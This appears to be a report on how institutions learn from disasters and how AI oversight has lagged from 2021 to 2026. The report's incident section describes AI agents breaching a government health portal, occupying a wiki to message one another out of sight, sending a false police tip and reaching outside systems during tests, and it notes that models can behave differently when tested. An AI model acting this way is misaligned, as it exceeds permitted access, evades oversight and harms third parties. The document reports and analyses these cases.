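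American Airlines runs a reporting scheme with its pilots' union and the FAA that can change training and procedures directly. But a single airline may see only one case of a rare problem and dismiss it as an isolated event, whereas the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can find the same problem across the country.

The number of reports filed with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented, because that number depends on pilots' incentives to report as well as on the level of danger.

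Those incentives depend partly on the courts. In March 2008, judges in a lawsuit over a Comair crash in Kentucky allowed the use of reports from the airline's confidential safety programme, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2008). The reports were relevant to the plaintiffs' claim that managers had failed to deal with serious safety problems, but pilots who expect their reports to be used in court have good reason not to write them.

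### Learning from very few events

As an industry becomes safer, it has fewer accidents to learn from. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) describes commercial aviation as, in a way, a victim of its own success.

If an industry averages one serious accident every two years and a new procedure doubles that rate, it should expect four accidents over the next four years instead of two. But it would have had a 14% chance of four or more even without the new procedure, so four accidents would be weak evidence of a problem. If there are 100 near misses for every accident, near misses would rise from 50 a year to 100, which would be obvious within months. Counting near misses works only if they have the same causes as accidents and people remain equally willing to report them.

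A clean record can also be misleading. After n independent uses without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand safe uses are therefore compatible with one failure in 333. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved more generally, in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, that no method can reliably estimate the combined probability of all outcomes not yet seen to within a given percentage of its true value without assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed.

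Organisations still have to learn from rare events. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways they try to do this. One is to examine a single event in detail, including each decision and what people knew at the time, instead of counting it as one data point. The other is to simulate events that have not happened. March and colleagues acknowledge that neither is sure to work. An organisation's members need to agree on an explanation before they can act together, but they may agree on a wrong one.

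With so few cases, interested parties can also choose the explanation that suits them. The political scientist Thomas Birkland gives examples in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013). Engineers who investigate a disaster tend to call for spending on infrastructure. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, some people blamed poor residents for choosing to live below sea level, which drew attention away from those in power.

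### The 1937 elixir and Three Mile Island

American drug law changed quickly after a mass poisoning in 1937. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

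*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the response to Elixir Sulfanilamide, which Massengill first shipped in early September. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, and three days later a New York doctor alerted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to tracking down the drug. With help from local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, but more than 100 people died.

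Some doctors hid what had happened. One in South Carolina told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five people and none had died. The inspector asked around town and eventually learned that four of the five had died.

The FDA could seize the drug only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. It did not, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to recover it. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* estimates that the seizures saved as many as 4,000 lives. That is roughly the number of deaths expected if the other 234 gallons had killed people at the same rate as the six that people drank, so it is not a measured effect.

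President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports. Companies now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

But most of the bill was much older than the disaster. Senator Royal Copeland had introduced the original version in June 1933. Cavers explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* why the bill took five years to pass. Almost every member of the House had businesses in their district that the bill would affect, and newspapers and magazines feared losing advertising. Opponents expected Congress to pass some bill eventually, so they worked to weaken it. Cavers had helped to draft the bill and admitted he was biased in its favour.

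The poisonings got the stalled bill through Congress and led legislators to strengthen it by adding the section on new drugs. Earlier deaths had not been enough to do this. The FDA's commissioner pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years.

The new section probably prevented a second disaster. Ballentine credits it with saving the United States from the thalidomide tragedy of the early 1960s, when a drug taken during pregnancy caused severe birth defects in Germany and Britain. That scandal helped Congress pass another pending bill, the Drug Amendments of 1962, which also required companies to prove that drugs worked.

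The American nuclear industry responded just as quickly to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a valve at the plant stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the cooling water before they found the problem. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors wanted to send operators clearer instructions, but the company had not sent them by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

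In December 1979, about nine months after the accident, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams to inspect plants and circulates reports of problems among them. Tamuz notes that it also encourages plants to share information about events too minor to require a report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

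American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own oversight body, may have contributed, but so did new regulations and changes in ownership, and output is only an indirect measure of safety. Pressure from other companies had limits. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal regulator shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

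### Birkland's focusing events

Political scientists call a disaster that suddenly draws attention to a problem a *focusing event*. Birkland uses the term for rare, harmful events that affect a particular community and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to see which ones change policy.

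Similar disasters can have different effects on policy. Birkland's lecture slides list several California earthquakes that each led to policy changes, but only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much.

Even a thorough investigation may change nothing, because its recommendations cost too much or opponents block them. Governments also sometimes act before they have learned anything. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in Birkland's view without any real analysis. Officials may also publish what he calls a "fantasy document", a report meant mainly to show that they have done something. His example of proper learning is the investigation into the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia*, after which NASA inspected heat shields much more closely and tried to stop foam from falling off the fuel tanks.

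Birkland concludes that reports do not often lead to real learning, but he bases this on selected cases and gives no success rate. Donahue and Tuohy (2006) make a similar observation in *Lessons We Don't Learn*. The White House's report on Hurricane Katrina identified problems with planning, communications and coordination that did not surprise people who worked in emergency response.

In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland revised his theory. He had assumed that disasters lead people to learn more about the real problem, but he now thinks their effects depend much more on circumstances. A disaster can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it may change nothing. The 1938 drug law fits this description well. The theory is less useful for prediction because researchers can judge how much attention an event attracted only afterward.

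Even policies that governments adopt may not last. In 1988, American law began to offer states money to reduce damage from future disasters, but only after a disaster had struck. Birkland reports in *Lessons of Disaster* that from 1988 to mid-1996 this spending was less than 2% of general disaster relief, although a later study estimated that each dollar spent on reducing damage saved four dollars.

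In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. Supporters credited it with limiting damage in Seattle from a 2001 earthquake, but the government ended it that year. Few disasters had tested the project, so its supporters had little proof that it worked. The attacks of September 2001 then shifted attention to terrorism. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the resulting reforms left the country less able to deal with natural disasters.

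### Organisational forgetting

Organisations can lose practical skills as well as policies. Manufacturers usually need less labour for each product as they gain experience, a pattern known as a learning curve. Linda Argote and Dennis Epple found in 1990 that some organisations improved greatly while others hardly improved, and they listed forgetting and staff turnover among the reasons.

A simple model treats knowledge as a stock that leaks:

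Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + q

K is the stock of useful knowledge in month t, q is the experience gained each month, and λ is the share of knowledge that survives from one month to the next. With steady production, K settles at q/(1 − λ). An organisation that keeps 95% of its knowledge each month ends up with the equivalent of 20 months' experience, however long it has existed. One that keeps 75% ends up with four months' worth. If production stops for a year, the first organisation still has 54% of its knowledge and the second has 3%.

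Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American wartime shipyards and concluded that knowledge gained through production disappears quickly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, reexamined the original records and found much less forgetting. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, economists who studied aircraft manufacturing argued that simpler causes than forgetting could explain the falls in productivity. Argote and Epple could not establish a link between productivity and turnover, an obvious possible cause.

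Safety knowledge may be easier to lose than shipbuilding skills. Welders practise their skills every day, but a safe organisation rarely has to deal with a serious accident, so it gains little new experience and even slow forgetting can erase what it knows. Drills and near-miss reports help to replenish that knowledge. Writing a lesson into a rule preserves the instruction, though people may later drop the rule if nobody remembers why it exists.

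### When the technology keeps changing

An institution can remember a lesson and still apply it to a case it no longer fits. One doctor had prescribed sulfanilamide in other forms for years without trouble, but six of his patients died after he prescribed Elixir Sulfanilamide, because his experience didn't cover its new solvent. The Boeing 757 caused a similar problem because the FAA set following distances by weight class, and the aircraft left stronger turbulence than its class suggested.

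AI developers may replace a model within months, so this problem can recur many times before a rule is revised. If 80% of lessons still hold after each new version and a version arrives every four months, only 13% hold after three years. More general lessons last longer. The lesson that staff must be able to report failures without punishment will probably outlast a list of one model's typical mistakes. If 98% of general lessons still hold after each new version, 83% hold after three years.

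Learning from disasters also depends on being able to recover from the first one. Suppose a technology gives an average of ten survivable warnings for every irreversible disaster, and that fully learning from any one warning removes the danger. If people learn from every warning, there is a 9% chance that the disaster happens before they have learned from one. If only 33% of warnings lead to lasting change, as in the five-step example, the chance is 23%. If only 8% do, it is 56%. Real warnings may be rarer than this, or have different causes from the disaster.

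Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy became safer as their institutions learned, but point out that this doesn't guarantee that AI will have adequate safeguards in time. Institutions can also restrict a dangerous use before it causes widespread harm, but this requires acting on incomplete evidence. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

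Simulation is one way to get evidence sooner, and developers already test AI models before release. But unlike aircraft, AI models can behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities.

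## How oversight of AI has kept up so far, 2021 to 2026

Governments have published the dates of most AI rules since 2021, so anyone can work out how long those rules took. A single total would hide the causes of delay, so it helps to separate the three lags Liu describes: *observational lag* (seeing the effects), *institutional lag* (responding to them) and *distributive lag* (getting help to the people who lose out). Liu defined all three for robots, so applying them to chatbots and AI agents extends the idea.

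Institutional lag can conveniently be measured from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because after that no government could easily overlook general-purpose AI. If GPT-3 was already enough warning in 2020, each delay is almost two and a half years longer.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. That took three years and three months, compared with an average of 17 months for EU laws agreed at first reading.

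The EU AI Act's slow passage had one advantage. The 2021 proposal had no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models, which have thousands of uses. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still working on the text, and they agreed on such duties in December 2023. If the Act had taken the average 17 months, it would have passed in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and legislators would probably have needed a second law to cover these models properly.

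The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's AI Office could enforce them only a year later. At METR's central doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon of AI systems doubled about seven times between ChatGPT's release and the date the duties applied, and about ten times by the date the AI Office could enforce them. The delay does not necessarily make the rules outdated, because a duty to assess a model's risks and report serious incidents can stay the same while the model improves.

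The high-risk duties have taken much longer, which the law firm Cooley attributes mainly to missing technical standards. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to decide how companies should test for it. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. Without a standard, it has to devise its own tests and hope that the regulator accepts them.

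The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. Starting early let two stages overlap, as they sometimes do in ordinary rulemaking, but when companies could realistically comply still depended on the slower stage.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. Legislators adopted it on 29 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the Act's main duties for high-risk systems would have started.

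| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| At least one official test environment, or "sandbox", in each member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Machine-readable labels on output from AI systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |

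The EU took just over eight months to pass the amending law, almost five times as fast as it had passed the original Act. The approaching deadline helped, because without an agreement companies would have faced the duties before the standards existed. Moving a date is also easier than designing a new duty. The eight months are therefore a poor guide to how quickly the EU could tighten the Act.

A better guide is the same law's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added the ban after users of the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026, and it began to apply on 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal. As with the American drug law of 1938, a suitable bill was already before the legislature when the scandal broke.

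Cooley also lists changes that weakened the Act without moving any dates. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now the Commission and member states must support companies in teaching them. Legislators rejected one relaxation that the Commission wanted, so companies must still register a system that falls in a listed category even if they judge it not to be high-risk.

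The 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems is long enough for 3.7 doublings, or about a 13-fold increase. A test designed for the hiring programs of 2024 may be out of date by December 2027.

The Commission had wanted the duties to begin some months after the standards were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Legislators instead made those the fixed start dates. Companies can now plan with more certainty, but the duties won't start sooner if the standards bodies finish early.

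### American states

California's legislature first tried to pass a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, in February 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced and just over three years after ChatGPT's release.

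According to Brookings, SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a frontier model before releasing it, including the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns from retaliation.

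New York followed in December 2025, after its governor negotiated changes that brought the state's bill closer to California's. By August 2026 three states had such laws, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. A law that copies existing practice is faster to pass because the leading companies have less to object to, but it also changes their behaviour less when it takes effect. Its main effects may be on companies that later try to drop the practice, or on developers that never adopted it.

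### Congress and the White House

The first broad federal response to AI came in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, when President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A president can issue an executive order quickly because it doesn't need Congress's approval, but the next president can revoke it just as easily.

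As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, but it had passed narrower AI rules. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, about eleven months after its introduction, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

The bill that has attracted the most attention began as a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. The draft included a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a bill on frontier oversight, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its main duties vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin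 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Progress then slowed. In August a Democratic member, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, he wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

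Observational lag explains little of this, because members of Congress knew about the issue. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow. Members disagreed about whether to act and who should be in charge. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes three bipartisan bills that would each give the central role to a different department: Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The Obernolte–Trahan bill lost support among some Democrats and safety advocates because it would override state laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax".

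Johnson and Trump met AI executives at the White House later that month. Afterwards, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported.

The midterm elections in November changed who controls some of the veto points. On 19 November the Democratic senator John Hickenlooper wrote to two colleagues that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and proposed a select committee on AI to help it keep pace. In the letter, published by his office (2026), he put the Democrats' likely strength at up to 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to set rules in the next Congress. In December, its *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst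 harms* (2026) again reported on plans.

Even with 56 seats, the Democrats would be short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need in practice, and of the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. If both chambers don't pass the FRONTIER Act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Even if the bill passed, its detailed rules would take longer. According to a summary from Congresswoman Trahan's office (2026), the bill sets 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, covering what a developer's safety framework must contain, how the government licenses outside auditors, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. If officials wrote all three sets at once and met the deadline, the rules would arrive about half a year after the law. OSHA's record suggests that statutory deadlines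 speed up rulemaking, but agencies may still miss them.

The White House meanwhile acted much faster. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the administration's stance shifted after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. By August, according to ARI, the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. The Republican senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that he thought officials were already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it".

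That response took four months at most, which would make it one of the fastest anywhere. But developers can't plan for criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply them consistently. LawAI called the June draft the best federal attempt so far to deal with these risks openly and on a sound legal basis, though it opposed passing that version because of its broad override of state laws and limited federal powers.

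### China

China's regulators issued binding rules on generative AI sooner than the EU or the United States. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, voices and faces. The rules, which took effect in January 2023, require providers to label some of this material and check users' identities.

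By April 2023, China's Cyberspace Administration had drafted further measures for services like ChatGPT. These took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. At METR's central rate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about twice in that time, compared with seven times before the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect.

Chinese ministries can issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature, so fewer bodies can block them. They also left some issues for later by calling the 2023 measures "interim". Consultation still changed the rules. The draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final measures only require effective steps to improve the data. The final text also exempts systems that developers don't offer to the public.

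China's speed is hard to compare with the EU's because their rules have different aims. The Chinese measures mainly aim to control what chatbots tell the public, including about politics. Censors can often judge that from the output, without understanding what else the model could do. China's quick rules on content are therefore weak evidence that it could regulate dangerous capabilities as quickly.

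In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreign users' access through websites or apps. Although the list was still a draft, exporters already had to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A temporary requirement like this shortens the delay before oversight begins because it applies while officials are still working on the permanent rule.

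### Treaties and declarations

Countries have reached international agreements on AI quickly only when the agreements were non-binding. In November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it applies only to countries that ratify it and leaves them wide discretion in how they deal with private companies.

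Three years after Bletchley, on 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. By Liu's test, such a public statement does not end the institutional lag.

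Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be extremely fast compared with the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Countries agreed in 2013 to discuss such weapons under an existing UN arms convention. They agreed to start developing rules on 21 November 2026, thirteen years later.

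Experts now have two more years to write U.N. rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Countries have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

Members of the arms convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. If 120 countries each had only a 2% chance of objecting in any given year, independently of one another, the chance that none objected would be 9%, and an agreement would take eleven years on average. Real objections come mostly from a few military powers and are far from independent. But the example shows why a body that needs unanimity can go a decade without an agreement even if almost every member is willing to agree.

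### Company safety frameworks

AI companies can change their own rules without a legislature, and many have done so often. They describe in their safety frameworks how they will test models for dangerous abilities and which safeguards they will then apply. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and say most such measures remained voluntary.

| Company | First version | Later versions up to February 2026 | Average gap |
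|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024, March 2025, May 2025, February 2026 | About 7 months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025, September 2025 | About 8 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 months |

A gap of seven months allows about 1.6 doublings, so a framework revised that often could stay close to current models. But some of these revisions relaxed the rules. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. A company may have good reason to change a promise it finds unworkable, but the number of revisions doesn't show whether the rules now fit the technology better.

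### From incident to changed practice

For several incidents in 2026, the delay in oversight can be measured from the event itself. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and that by November, five months after the breach, his government was planning new rules that were not yet in force.

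In another case, OpenAI agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. This became public only after outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI also notified the European Commission, which refused to say when it was notified.

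That date matters because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since joined them. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance with the Act, sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

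LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the duty to report depends on how regulators interpret "serious incident". The definition centres on actual harm, so an alarming event with minor effects may not count. Air traffic controllers at La Guardia had the same problem with a near miss that did not fit their formal definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach.

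A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, even under a clear deadline. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If a company takes 60 days to detect an incident and 15 to report it, cutting the reporting limit to one day shortens the total by less than a fifth, while halving the detection time shortens it by two-fifths.

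Anthropic described this and other unintended actions on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension came about three months after the false tip. It also came ten weeks after a first warning on 30 July, when the company disclosed that Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

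Three months is very fast for an institution. Anthropic needed nobody's permission, and it would not need permission to restore the access either. Its decision also does not bind other developers, and the warning that United Airlines gave its own pilots in 1974 had the same limitation.

These cases probably understate observational lag, because incidents that nobody has found yet have no detection time. They also come from a few companies that published details or that outside researchers examined. A company with no known incidents may be safer or may just be looking less carefully.

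### Help for people who lose out

Distributive lag is the hardest of the three to put a date on. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people still pick and pack them. The workers keep their jobs, so employment statistics don't change even if the workers' hours and bargaining power do. Counts of a country's robots don't help much either, because they don't show which tasks the robots took over.

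The same gap exists for AI software. Hickenlooper's letter mentions young people who fear that AI is removing entry-level jobs, but layoff counts do not include graduates who never get a first job. Unemployment benefits usually start after someone loses a job, and none of the AI laws described above pays for retraining or replaces lost income. Liu finds that the amended AI Act, robot-safety standards and voluntary risk frameworks all fail to cover this area. Governments therefore cannot reliably date the start of the delay, and they have no response that would end it.

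The table below leaves out distributive lag for that reason. Its delays start from different events, so they can't rank the institutions precisely.

| Layer | Start | Response | Delay | Binding? | Weakened or postponed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, stand-alone high-risk AI | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties due December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | Yes | Postponed by 16 months |
| EU, high-risk AI in products | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties due August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | Yes | Postponed by 12 months |
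| EU, general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Duties from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 2 years 8 months, then 3 years 8 months | Yes | No |
| EU, AI-made sexual images | Grok scandal, around January 2026 | Ban from December 2026 | About 11 months | Yes | No |
| California | ChatGPT, November 2022 | SB 53, January 2026 | 3 years 1 month | Yes | Milder than the bill vetoed in 2024 |
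| US president, 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Executive order, October 2023 | 11 months | Yes, while in force | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Congress, frontier models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | None by early December 2026 | 4 years so far | No law yet | Not applicable |
| White House, 2026 | Mythos announcement, April 2026 | Releases held back by August 2026 | 4 months at most | In practice, on unpublished criteria | Unknown |
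| China, generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Interim measures, August 2023 | 8½ months | Yes | Softer than the draft |
| Autonomous weapons | Decision to hold talks, 2013 | Decision to develop rules, November 2026 | 13 years | Undecided | No text yet |
| International declarations | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris Call, November 2026 | 3 years | No | No deadlines to postpone |
| Australia, Medicare breach | Breach, June 2026 | New rules planned by November 2026 | 5 months so far | Not yet | Not applicable |
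| Anthropic, internal evaluations | False police tip, July 2026 | Internet access suspended, October 2026 | About 3 months | Only by its own decision | No sign of it by early December |

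## Ways to shorten the delay, and what they cost

In the lag model, an institution falls less far behind if the rules it needs change more slowly, if it takes less time to put a new rule into force, or if it closes more of the remaining gap each year. Most proposals for keeping up with AI do one of these things.

Suppose the needed rule moves by three doublings a year. An institution that halves its gap every two years, but always bases its corrections on the technology of a year earlier, settles about 11.7 doublings behind. The table shows how much three improvements would reduce that gap.

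| Change | Lag afterwards |
|---|---|
| The needed rule moves half as fast | 5.8 doublings |
| The fixed delay falls from a year to three months | 9.4 |
| The institution halves its gap every year | 7.3 |

Slowing the rate at which new rules are needed helps most here, because it also means less changes during the fixed delay. But some of these improvements are harder to achieve than others, and each has its own drawback.

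### Rules that need less rewriting

A law that limits a factory's pollution, rather than naming the filter it must use, does not go out of date when engineers invent a better filter. Liability for harm needs even less detail, because it leaves companies to look for the dangers themselves.

The European Union's product liability directive of 1985 lasted nearly four decades. An injured person had to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer had been careless. The directive defined products as movable goods and electricity, which left lawyers arguing about whether it covered software. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a replacement that includes software and AI. Legislators adopted it in October 2024, for products sold from 9 December 2026. The update therefore took more than four years from proposal to application,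 although the basic principle stayed the same.

Liability also deters a company only up to what it can pay. If a firm worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm's expected loss is only $100 million. Some disasters would also be irreversible, however much the firm paid afterward.

Broad wording can also just move the delay somewhere else, as it did when companies had to wait for technical standards under the EU's AI Act.

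### Adjusting a treaty without renegotiating it

Lawmakers can decide in advance who may change a rule and within what limits. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty that protects the ozone layer, does this. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1998, according to the EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

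Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals through a procedure called adjustment. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. Members first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Six months after the official notice, the adjustment binds every member, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which countries have to ratify.

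Members used both procedures at the same meeting in London in June 1990. They used an adjustment to bring forward the end of CFCs, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The amendment, which added more chemicals and a fund for developing countries, took effect on 10 August 1992, more than 25 months after the meeting (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993).

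At METR's central doubling time, AI's time horizon would grow almost fourfold in the shorter period and about 60-fold in the longer one.

Most of the adjustments that members adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 also took about eight months to take effect, entering into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings in all.

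The procedure is fast because it only changes numbers and dates for chemicals that members have already agreed to control. An AI treaty could adjust a testing threshold in the same way, but covering a danger the treaty didn't already list would still require the slower process.

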